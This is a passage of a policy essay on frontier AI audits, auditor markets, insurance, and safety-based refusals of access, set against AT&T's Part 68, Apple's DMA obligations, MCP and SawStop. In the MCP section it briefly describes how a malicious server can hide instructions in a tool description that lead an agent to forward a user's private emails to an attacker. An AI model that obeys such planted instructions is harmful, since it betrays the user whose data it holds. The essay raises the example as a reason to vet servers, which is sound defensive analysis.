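*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such an auditor would need to reach a trustworthy conclusion. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already assess AI models, so some would benefit if audits became common. The contributors also know better than most people what current assessments miss.

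The first requirement is that auditors should have access to non-public information in proportion to what they are trying to establish. This includes a model's internals and training, how the company divides its computing power, records of its safety decisions, and interviews with its staff. Some of this is commercially sensitive or would help an attacker. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI model could summarise records that are too sensitive for auditors to see directly.

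The audit should also cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues point out that an AI model can do harm even if the developer never releases it, so testing only the public version isn't enough. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Match the best current practice, which still relies heavily on information from the company | Recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
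| AAL-2 | See more private information, trust company statements less and examine risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take even less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The baseline would apply to many companies besides the market leaders. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo were both less than six months behind at release, so they would fall well within the definition.

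Assurance levels could help a small developer if customers understood them. A bank could ask every supplier for AAL-1 and accept it from any accredited auditor. But if customers treated the levels as a ranking, a large developer could advertise AAL-2 and make AAL-1 look inadequate, even for an AI model that only summarises invoices. Customers should ask for the level their use requires.

An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, with automated checks between deeper reviews. This makes sense for safety, but it makes auditing a recurring cost.

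METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks and covered only that one question. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads and works 46 weeks, an assessment of that size costs about $183,000, and four a year would cost about $730,000. That is 7.3% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 million and 0.007% for one that earns $10 billion. Assessing a small company should take less time because it has fewer staff and systems to examine, but it is unlikely to take a thousand times less.

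### The shortage of auditors

The United States has no official accreditation scheme for auditors of frontier AI. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular are among the few private organisations with a record of testing frontier models before release. A company could also meet the 31 December deadline by hiring a large accounting firm. Such a firm knows how to check whether managers follow their own procedures, but few accountants could judge whether those procedures would stop a dangerous AI model.

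The six signatories need only a small workforce. If each wanted four assessments a year, each the size of the one METR carried out at Anthropic, the work would take 672 person-weeks, or about 15 people working full time. The difficulty is finding 15 people with the right experience who don't already work for a developer. If the six companies hire them all on annual contracts, a newcomer will have to train its own auditors or wait for those contracts to end.

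Stricter independence rules initially worsen the shortage of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving between a developer and an auditing firm. These precautions are sensible because an auditor who hopes to work at OpenAI next year may go easy on it now. But many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked at one of the companies they would examine.

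Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular subjects, which would make entry easier than a single demanding licence would. A ten-person security firm could qualify to test a model's hacking skills without employing anyone who understands virology, and it could join a larger group for a full audit. The programme would still need to be faster than OSHA's. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude in their Carnegie report that California will have to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem for its frontier AI law to work.

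Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. It supervises the firms that audit American public companies, and the SEC approves its rules. More than a thousand firms have registered with it, yet four of them audit nearly all of the 500 largest companies. Such supervision can improve audits, but it won't necessarily give companies many auditors to choose from.

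### Who pays the auditor

Companies pay Moody's to rate them, and AI developers are likely to pay their auditors at first too. Anthropic has proposed a version of this in a draft federal bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind the bill lists would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

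Registration should admit more evaluators than a strict licence would. The payment rule is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator paid the same fee for a good or bad report may still write a favourable one in the hope of winning next year's contract. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation went further and urged Congress to make audits compulsory and independent (ARI, 2026).

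A regulator could remove much of the temptation by assigning auditors to developers. In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar system for ratings of complex bonds, but the final law required only a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea. For AI, the regulator could fund the audits through a levy on revenue. A levy of 0.01% would take $1 million from a developer with $10 billion in revenue and $1,000 from one with $10 million. The small developer could then have the same auditor as the large one but pay less. Large companies would correctly object that they were paying for their competitors' audits, but they would also benefit if those audits prevented an accident that turned the public against AI.

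### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would have the federal government decide who tests frontier models, but they differ on who would do the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the newest versions. All three would leave stronger state laws in place and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests | Approval before release |
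|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Required |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Not required |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | No licence, but models must meet federal standards and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

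Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Licensing gives the government the most control, but it also makes a shortage of testers most harmful to competition. Suppose the approved organisations can assess 40 models a year and developers submit 50. After one year, ten models would be waiting, which is three months of testing. The leading developers can book their tests far ahead, but a start-up with one product might have nothing new to sell for those three months.

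The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the July version with Trahan's support. It would have an under secretary of commerce license private verification organisations and write the licensing rules within 180 days (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The June draft gave the licensing job to the federal testing centre, with $100 million a year and the power to charge fees, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

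Under the July bill, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports it, every large developer would hire an auditor to certify that it follows its own safety framework. For very large developers, a licensed organisation would also judge whether the framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. Many firms could do the auditor's job, since it mostly involves comparing what a company does with what it has promised. The scarce experts are needed only to judge the frameworks of the very large developers. PRIA, a website that summarises legislation, puts the revenue thresholds for the two groups at $50 million and $5 billion. Congressman Scott Franklin, a supporter of the bill quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, said that it covers only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone.

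According to PRIA, the July bill also included conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers and required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to monitor whether there were enough verifiers. This is a useful precaution because Congress would learn of a shortage from an official report, not only from developers waiting for verification.

The SAFE AI Act would give the main task to government evaluators instead of private testers. They would work inside the companies and test AI models before the companies used them internally or released them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Jacobs said in a statement on the outline that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,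 2026), whereas Trump had said in September that AI companies should police themselves.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the Act's biggest problem, because AI is advancing so fast. The delay has some value for competition, since the government could use it to train evaluators. If testing became mandatory before there were enough evaluators, it would most hurt the developers at the back of the queue.

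### Can the federal centre be a neutral tester?

Government testing looks attractive while there are few leading developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework that assumes private assessors, who would have to build their industry from scratch. The paper argues that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. A government tester also has no need to please developers to win contracts.

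The natural candidate is the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is meant to be an independent part of the department.

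An informal reporting line matters more if the centre gains the power to hold up a release, though it doesn't prove that anyone has changed a test result. With that power, a president could delay a model from a company that had criticised him and hurry one from a company that had supported him, and each decision could look like a technical judgement. A three-month delay would be about as long as the entire lead that the best closed models have over the best open-weight ones. The large developers have staff in Washington to argue their case, which a newcomer probably lacks.

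Congress could limit this danger by giving the centre's director a fixed term, publishing the criteria for passing and letting developers appeal to someone outside the White House. A deadline would help too. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a developer may release its model if the centre doesn't finish the evaluation in time. This keeps small companies from waiting indefinitely, but a centre without the budget for enough staff would let dangerous models through.

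### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers might check developers' safety without waiting for a government to test every model. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect developers and charge careful ones less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this reduces harm. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

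Insurance can help when a company is "judgment-proof", the legal term for one that could cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a developer has $100 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. It can lose only its $100 million, so its expected loss is $1 million. A safety measure that costs $3 million and halves the risk would save the developer $500,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the measure, even though doing so would reduce the expected damage by $5 million.

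Suppose the law requires insurance for the full $1 billion. An insurer that charges only enough to cover its expected payments sets the premium at $10 million. If the developer halves the risk, the premium falls to $5 million, and the $3 million measure pays for itself. But this works only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen. If it charges $10 million either way, the developer saves nothing by being careful, whereas it would have saved $500,000 with no insurance. Economists call this weakening of the incentive to take care moral hazard.

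Insurance therefore improves safety only if insurers inspect well enough to outweigh moral hazard. They have sometimes done so by enforcing safety codes, auditing their customers and paying for research. In other cases they underpriced policies to win market share, or encouraged customers to comply only on paper and hide information. Trout sees the most potential for insurance in covering catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because customers already punish a company whose product fails them. Tsoy's model of paying customers leaves out these risks.

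Trout doesn't expect the market to produce this result on its own. He recommends a law that requires a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a single specialised mutual, an insurer that the developers own jointly. A single insurer has no competitor to undercut and can learn from every developer's incidents. The law would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. Mattel's laboratories raised a similar worry, although the Commission had to approve them. Trout thinks a broad mandate with little cover and few restrictions would be worse.

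American nuclear plants buy their basic liability cover from one pool, American Nuclear Insurers. Many of the original plant owners were regional monopolies with little reason to exclude one another. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers, and a mutual insurer owned by the largest of them could set conditions that favored their own models. If the law made its cover compulsory, a newcomer would depend on a single insurer owned by its rivals.

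The premium could also become a fixed cost, because the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic depends more on its abilities and safeguards than on its developer's sales. A $10 million premium is 10% of the assets of a developer with $100 million, but 0.1% for one with $10 billion. Restricting the mandate to a few major developers exempts smaller ones until they grow past the threshold. To protect them after that, the law could give every developer the right to join the mutual on published terms and let an independent actuary review each developer's premium.

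## Safety as a reason to refuse access or connection

A company that controls something its rivals need can also refuse to deal with them, saying that connecting them would be dangerous. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) gave this reason for decades to keep other companies' equipment off its network. The dispute ended after more than 20 years with a published technical standard, which let anyone sell a telephone that met it.

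### A ban on everything AT&T did not supply

In the mid-1950s AT&T ran America's long-distance network and provided local service to more than 80% of the country's telephones. It also supplied nearly all the equipment on its customers' premises. Its tariff, or terms of service, banned any "device not furnished by the telephone company", and AT&T could cut off a customer who attached one. The ban reflected a real concern, because a telephone sends electrical signals into a shared network.

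The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece so that nobody nearby could overhear a call. In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, upheld AT&T's ban on it because it could garble speech, although it did the network no harm. An appeals court overturned that decision a year later, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". The FCC then ordered AT&T to allow all harmless devices. *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (Oakes, 1983) recounts that AT&T rewrote its tariff but still excluded customers' own telephone systems.

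It also kept out the Carterfone, which linked a two-way radio to the telephone network. An operator put an ordinary handset in the Carterfone's cradle, and a circuit switched on the radio whenever the telephone caller spoke. Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966.

AT&T told the FCC that it needed absolute control over every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for making the whole system work. It argued that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and that the equipment's makers would resist any network improvement that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, Johnson (1968) answered for the FCC that AT&T could set reasonable standards for outside equipment and revise them when the network changed, and that owners of old devices would then have to rebuild them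 or stop using them. The FCC's hearing examiner had recommended an exception for the Carterfone alone, but the FCC struck down the tariff's entire ban on outside devices because it treated harmless and harmful devices alike.

### The box that AT&T rented out

In late 1968, AT&T replaced the ban with a requirement that customers connect other companies' equipment through a "protective connecting arrangement", a box that AT&T designed, installed, maintained and charged for. The box would screen out harmful signals, so AT&T would not have to examine the equipment behind it. Customers who rented AT&T's own equipment didn't need a box.

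Even a cheap box could lead a customer to choose AT&T's telephone over a rival's. If AT&T rented out a telephone for $2 a month and a rival sold one for $48 that lasted four years, the rival's would cost $1 a month. A box that cost $1.50 a month would raise that to $2.50.

AT&T had considered publishing technical standards instead. According to its own account in the Litton case, an internal group thought standards were feasible but feared antitrust trouble if AT&T judged its competitors' equipment, and worried that people would install or maintain good equipment badly. The economic historian Temin is fairly sympathetic to AT&T in *Did regulation keep pace with technology?*. He sees the box as its first step towards competition and thinks critics might have been milder if AT&T had given it away. But he points out that military bases and television networks had long connected their own equipment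 without a box, apparently without trouble.

The evidence of danger was weak. State regulators feared that telephone companies would lose revenue and have to raise household bills. In 1973 they published a study of 1,523 problems with customers' own equipment and concluded that the equipment had made the service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

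The risk was still real in some cases. Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine powered by four batteries, which seemed obviously harmless but had a design fault that could cause harm in the right circumstances. Phonemate solved the problem by putting a protective circuit, supplied by AT&T, in every machine. The National Academy of Sciences also reported that outside equipment could harm the network and that AT&T's box was an appropriate protection. It added that certification could work as well if a regulator ran it.

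Two courts later took a harsher view of AT&T. Litton, which sold office telephone systems, claimed that the box had driven it out of the market. A jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith, and the trial judge, Conner (1985), put the final judgment at $276,774,729. In the government's antitrust case, *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co.*, Greene (1981) found evidence that the boxes were often late or unavailable, and that AT&T had held back support for certification to "buy time". Greene had not yet heard AT&T's defence, and the two sides settled in 1982 before he made a final ruling.

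### Part 68

The FCC announced its replacement for the box in October 1975. The new rules, known as Part 68, took full effect two years later, after the telephone companies and several states had lost in court. They protected the network against four harms, which FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) lists:

- electrical danger to telephone workers
- damage to telephone company equipment
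- malfunction of billing equipment
- worse service for people other than the two on the call

The rules defined each harm in terms a laboratory could measure. A modem, for example, could send no more than about an eighth of a milliwatt into the line, averaged over any three seconds, because a stronger signal might leak into other people's calls. It also had to wait two seconds after answering before sending data, so that the billing equipment could register the call. Part 68 did not set standards for how good a telephone sounded, because an owner annoyed by a bad one could buy another.

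A maker had a sample of each model tested, sent the results to the FCC and received a registration number to put on every unit of that model. Customers then connected the product through a standard plug and socket. Unregistered equipment could still be connected through AT&T's box. The telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same rules, although the FCC exempted most of what they already had in use.

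According to the dissent in the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), AT&T's companies first estimated that registering their equipment would cost $300 million in the first year, then lowered the estimate to $94 million after the FCC simplified the programme. The dissenting judge thought the FCC should have studied the effect on household bills before going ahead. Telephone companies had been overcharging businesses for equipment to keep home service cheap, and by one estimate, losing this subsidy would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. The majority replied that states could subsidise home service in other ways.

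Part 68 borrowed much of its technical detail from the telephone companies' internal standards, because few other people understood the network well enough. Rivals could use those standards because the FCC had published them and, above all, because telephone companies had to connect any equipment that complied. The FCC later called this duty the fundamental obligation in the rules.

AT&T's share of office switchboard sales fell from 100% in 1968 to 45% in 1980, according to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*. Part 68 doesn't explain all of that decline, because competitors had been selling switchboards with AT&T's box for most of the period. For ordinary telephones, the FCC wrote in 2000 that its rules had created a vibrant market with many suppliers and very low prices. The FCC was judging its own programme, but its account fits what shoppers could see by then. Modems also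 became common.

There is less direct evidence about harm to the network after 1977. When the FCC asked the industry in 1999 whether it still needed the rules, every part of it, including the makers who had to comply, wanted to keep protection against all four harms. Their main complaint was delay, because the FCC had to go through a formal procedure to change a technical limit. It let some new products, including early broadband modems, onto the market through individual waivers. In 2001 it handed the technical criteria and equipment approval to private bodies (FCC, *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment*, 2001), but the telephone companies still had a duty to connect.

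### A test for safety refusals

AT&T's engineers seem to have sincerely feared outside equipment, yet a jury found that the company had acted in bad faith. As in the conduit case, motives are a poor guide, and the telephone case suggests four things to check instead:

- Stated harm: the owner names a specific harm and explains how a rival's product could cause it.
- Published criteria: a rival can find out in advance what it must do to gain access.
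- Equal treatment: the owner's own products follow the same rule.
- Outside review: someone without a stake in the market can examine the danger and overturn a refusal.

| | Ban, until 1968 | AT&T's box | Part 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated harm | Loss of control over the system | Harmful signals, with little data | Four measurable harms |
| Published criteria | None that an outside device could meet | Rent the box | Technical limits and registration |
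| Equal treatment | No | No | Yes, except for most existing equipment |
| Outside review | Only after years of litigation | The FCC let it take effect without approving it | FCC and the courts |

Equal treatment is the hardest of the four to fake, because an owner that invents a pointless requirement has to meet it too. But it isn't complete protection because, as in the fixed-cost model, a large company may gladly pay to meet a requirement that a small one can't afford.

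A refusal that fails the test may still prevent real harm, but the owner hasn't given others enough reason to believe it does. Regulators can then ask the owner for the missing justification.

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple's iPhone works more smoothly with Apple's own watches and headphones than with other companies'. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple and a few other large platforms, which the law calls gatekeepers, to give rivals free access to the operating system features that the gatekeepers' own products use. Gatekeepers may still take measures to protect the system's integrity, but these must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the gatekeeper must justify them, according to the European Commission's *Interoperability*.

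In September 2024 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what this meant for Apple, according to its page *Apple specification proceedings*. It issued both decisions in March 2025. One sets out how Apple must handle developers' requests for access. The other covers nine features, including showing notifications on a smartwatch and sending data quickly between nearby devices, according to MacTech's *Apple isn't happy with the latest decisions regarding the DMA* (2025). Neither carries a fine, because the Commission was specifying what Apple had to do and had not found that Apple had broken the law.

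Apple objected that rivals could misuse this access. It singled out Meta, which had made more requests than any other company, and said Meta could read people's messages and track what they did on their phones. It also warned that notifications can contain private messages, and that a list of the Wi-Fi networks a person has joined can reveal where they have been. Apple also raised objections unrelated to security, complaining of red tape and of having to give new features away to companies that didn't have to follow the same rules.

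| Apple's objection | Could a technical rule meet it? |
|---|---|
| Notifications would expose private messages | Largely: the user chooses which apps' notifications to forward, and only the watch can decrypt them |
| Saved Wi-Fi networks reveal places | Yes: share only the networks the user approves |
| A company could combine many kinds of access to monitor someone | Partly: ask the user about each kind separately and limit what the company may keep |
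| Rivals get Apple's work for free | No, because this is a commercial objection |

The first two objections resemble the four harms in Part 68, since each involves specific information and a specific way it could leak. The complaint about Meta is harder to deal with, because the danger depends on what Meta does with the data after it leaves the phone. European data protection law already restricts such use. Apple can reasonably reply that users will blame Apple first if something goes wrong, much as AT&T feared that its customers would blame it for a faulty Carterfone.

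Apple's difficulty is justifying why its own products should get access that other companies' products don't. An Apple Watch already receives notifications and Wi-Fi details from the iPhone, so Apple has to argue that it can be trusted with this data and others can't. That may well be true of some companies, but Apple should then publish what a company must do to earn that trust.

In late 2025, Apple also treated rivals equally by removing a feature instead of sharing it. It stopped iPhones in the EU from automatically sharing Wi-Fi details with the Apple Watch, which left European customers worse off without helping any competitor. Part 68 didn't have this problem, because AT&T could not realistically stop connecting telephones.

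Apple asked the EU's General Court to annul the decisions in 2025, but the challenge doesn't automatically suspend them. The deadlines for individual features ran through 2025 and 2026, and developers can follow many of their requests on a public tracker. In January 2026 the Commission opened similar proceedings about AI services on Google's Android, and its page now lists the resulting decision. Google had warned that more rules could compromise privacy and security. The outcome matters to AI developers because an assistant that can open apps and read the screen is far more useful than one that can't, and Google's Gemini competes with their assistants on Android.

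### Connecting AI agents to tools

An AI agent needs access to other software to book a flight or search a company's files. Developers used to write a separate connection for each pair of products, so ten AI applications and 100 tools needed up to 1,000 connections. With a common protocol, each product needs only one, or 110 in total. Anthropic released such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it the following year.

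A tool's owner sets up an MCP server, a program that describes what the tool can do. The AI application gets a list of actions from the server, with the information each one needs, and gives it to the model along with the user's request. If the model selects an action, such as searching a calendar for Tuesday, the application sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model. The application can prompt the user for permission before any action is carried out.

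In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic set up the new foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The foundation's board controls the budget and decides which projects to take on. The protocol's maintainers kept control of its technical direction, and anyone can propose a change in public. At the time of the transfer, the lead maintainers worked at Anthropic and could veto changes. Anthropic therefore kept influence over the protocol, but it can't take the protocol back, and anyone may copy and change the published version.

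The protocol standardizes connections, as the telephone plug did, but it comes with no duty to connect. An AI application can refuse a server, a tool's owner can refuse an application, and a developer can refuse to sell its model to either of them. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI planned to acquire the coding tool company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's paid direct access to its models. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He didn't claim that Windsurf was dangerous, and an open protocol could not have preserved its access.

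Other refusals have a plausible safety reason. A malicious server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads and may follow. An agent connected to both that server and someone's email could then forward that person's private emails to an attacker. A company that runs an AI application therefore has good reason to check servers before recommending them to users. It would pass the test if it published the checks, applied them to its own connectors and let rejected developers appeal to an outside security laboratory.

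Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, would do less well. In May 2025 it changed its terms to stop other companies from copying and storing customers' messages in bulk. This hurt firms such as Glean, which indexes a business's documents and messages so that staff can search them together. Salesforce cited the need to protect customers' data as AI spread. The rule was public, and large copies of private messages are a real risk. But Slack's own search also relies on stored messages, and businesses could no longer choose to let Glean index their conversations. Slack later let other companies search messages without storing them, which addresses the stated harm more precisely but leaves a rival's search dependent on Slack.

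### Who was allowed to use Claude Mythos Preview

The most serious safety refusals in AI concern the models themselves. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it would not release it to the general public. The company gave access to a group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. It named 11 partners besides itself:

- Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, which make widely used software, hardware or cloud services
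- the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorgan Chase
- the Linux Foundation

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Anthropic's reason was that the model had found thousands of serious, unfixed flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. If everyone had got the model on the same day, attackers could have started using such flaws at once, while software makers would have needed weeks or months to fix them. The AI Security Institute's cyber range results also showed a clear jump in hacking ability.

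AT&T's engineers worried about wrong numbers, dropped calls and billing errors. A regulator could let people connect telephones and see what happened, because it could disconnect a faulty one before much went wrong. But nobody can take back a working attack on a hospital's computers, so it would be unreasonable to demand proof of past harm from Anthropic, as the FCC did from AT&T. Test results have to serve as the evidence instead.

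The criteria for admission were much less clear than the danger. "Critical software" is a sensible category, but a small security company or a second bank couldn't tell from it how to qualify. Four of the named partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had also invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. Anyone choosing partners would probably have included them, because so many people depend on their software, but outsiders couldn't confirm this without published criteria.

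OpenAI took a somewhat different approach with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to use its models for defensive security work, and companies could apply for their teams. In April OpenAI offered approved users a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. A two-person firm can pass an identity check as easily as a bank can, but the check is weaker protection because a criminal can have a valid passport. Selecting 50 well-known organisations, as Anthropic did, is safer in that respect, although Bloomberg reported in April that a few unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor.

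### Did the admitted companies gain?

Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in free use of the model, or up to about $2 million each if shared equally among some 50 organisations. Finding the flaws was probably worth more to them. Mozilla, which also had early access, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in a single version of its Firefox browser.

For a software maker, most of this benefit goes to its users, and some reaches other companies' products. Google's repairs to Chrome, for example, also help the smaller browsers that use the same underlying code. A software company that was left out would have been at a disadvantage if customers compared security records, but it faced no new cost and could still sell its product.

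Security companies are a more worrying case because they sell the ability to find and stop attacks. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could learn to work with the model months before a smaller competitor and tell customers that they had it. Their sales depend on too many other things to show how much early access was worth. The exclusive period was at least fairly short. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to ordinary customers with safeguards and offered Mythos 5 to vetted organisations.

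That arrangement continues with the current models, so the test now applies to a permanent vetting system instead of an emergency measure. The stated harm is still convincing. Equal treatment deserves more attention, because Anthropic also sells a service that scans customers' code for security flaws. If that service used a model with looser safeguards while a rival scanner had to use the public version, Anthropic would have an advantage much like AT&T's when only other companies' telephones needed the box. Anthropic could avoid this by holding its own product team to the same vetting and limits on use as outside applicants.

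The largest gap is the lack of outside review. The AI Security Institute can assess how dangerous a model is, but a company that Anthropic turns down has no independent body to ask whether the refusal was fair. Anthropic could let a small panel of security experts hear appeals in confidence. It could also publish how many organisations apply, how many it accepts and how long they wait, broken down by the size of the organisation. Waiting times matter because a start-up that waits four months while a large company waits two weeks is at a disadvantage even if both are accepted.

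Such a restriction should also have an end date or a condition for ending it. AT&T's box stayed compulsory for almost nine years, partly because nothing in the tariff required AT&T to show that the box was still necessary. The justification can weaken much faster for AI models, because open-weight models are only months behind. Once anyone can download a model with the same hacking ability as Anthropic's, refusing a rival security company access to Anthropic's model protects the public much less, and Anthropic would need to explain why the refusal should continue.

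## Safety technology under patent or at a price

A patent owner can refuse to license it without arguing that a rival's product is dangerous. This right matters most when a safety rule requires the patented technology, because rivals must then buy a licence or leave the market. American table saw makers fought for years over a proposed rule of this kind.

### How a rule changes the price of a licence

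Suppose a saw maker earns $60 on each saw it sells without a safety device. The device costs $74 in parts, and customers will pay $150 extra for it. With the device, the maker would earn $136 a saw before royalties, so it would pay the patent owner at most $76. If the government bans saws without the device, the maker earns nothing without a license, so it would pay up to $136. The ban raises the most the owner can charge by $60, although the invention is no better.

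If another company offered a different device that costs $100 in parts and needs no licence, the maker could earn $110 with it, so it would pay the patent owner at most $26, with or without the rule. A regulator should therefore find out whether a second method exists before it makes the rule. It also has the most influence over the patent owner then, because the owner still wants something from it. Many standards bodies ask for licensing promises at the same stage.

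### A saw that stops when it touches skin

SawStop's table saws send a weak electrical signal through the blade. Touching the blade changes the signal, which triggers a brake. The brake stops the blade, and the blade's momentum pulls it down out of reach. The owner must then replace the brake cartridge, for about $95, and usually the blade. Aluminium and very wet wood can also set off the brake, so users can switch the system off for a cut.

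Stephen Gass and two others associated with SawStop asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 2003 to require this kind of protection. The agency proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). Under the proposal, a saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving towards the blade at one metre a second, which would give the saw about 3.5 thousandths of a second to react.

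The CPSC estimated that table saw blades cause 49,176 injuries a year that need medical treatment. About 9% are amputations, which account for more than half of the total cost of $3.97 billion. The industry's voluntary standard had required better blade guards since 2010, but the number of injuries had not fallen. UL twice held ballots on adding protection like SawStop's to that standard, and both failed.

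The table gives the CPSC's estimates for the rule. The last row is a recalculation, because the agency's net benefit seems to count all of the harm as prevented, although the agency assumed elsewhere that the devices would prevent 90% of it.

| | If costs are low | If costs are high |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost of a small "bench" saw, with replacement parts | $311 | $769 |
| Fall in table saw sales | 17% | 50% |
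| Total cost per year | $208 million | $401 million |
| Net benefit per year | $2.32 billion | $1.28 billion |
| Net benefit at 90% effectiveness | $2.07 billion | $1.11 billion |

The cheapest saws, which sold for about $130, would have cost $400 or more. These figures leave out royalties, which the CPSC could not estimate and treated as a transfer between companies, not a cost to society. That is standard practice, but such transfers can affect competition. A royalty of $50 on all 540,000 saws in the low-cost case would come to $27 million a year, most of it paid by SawStop's competitors.

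Manufacturers objected that the rule would create a monopoly. Their trade association put the cost of redesign at $2 million to $10 million per company, while SawStop said tooling for its first bench saw had cost about $700,000. Seven of the 23 suppliers were small. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that speaks for small businesses, warned in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that most, if not all, small makers would leave the market.

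The CPSC replied that the rule required a result but let makers choose how to achieve it. Bosch had built a saw that used a small explosive charge to fire the blade downwards without damaging it, and the Felder Group had one that used electromagnets. The agency also proposed giving makers three years to comply, partly so that they could develop more alternatives.

This reply was weaker than it looked, because the freedom to choose a method doesn't help rivals much if one company's patents cover most of the affordable ones. SawStop had already taken Bosch to the US International Trade Commission, which found in 2017 that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents and banned imports of Bosch's saw. Felder offered its system only on a saw that cost more than $25,000.

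### One patent out of a hundred

In February 2024 SawStop (2024) promised to give the public one important patent, number 9,724,840, on the day a rule took effect. Its chief executive said opponents had called this patent their main obstacle.

Two CPSC commissioners were unconvinced. In *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, Feldman and Dziak (2024) pointed out that SawStop had more than 100 patents. Its chief executive had avoided promising fair licences for the others, telling the agency, "We are not a gatekeeper." That May, SawStop sued Felder, whose system the CPSC had cited as evidence of competition, over three of those other patents.

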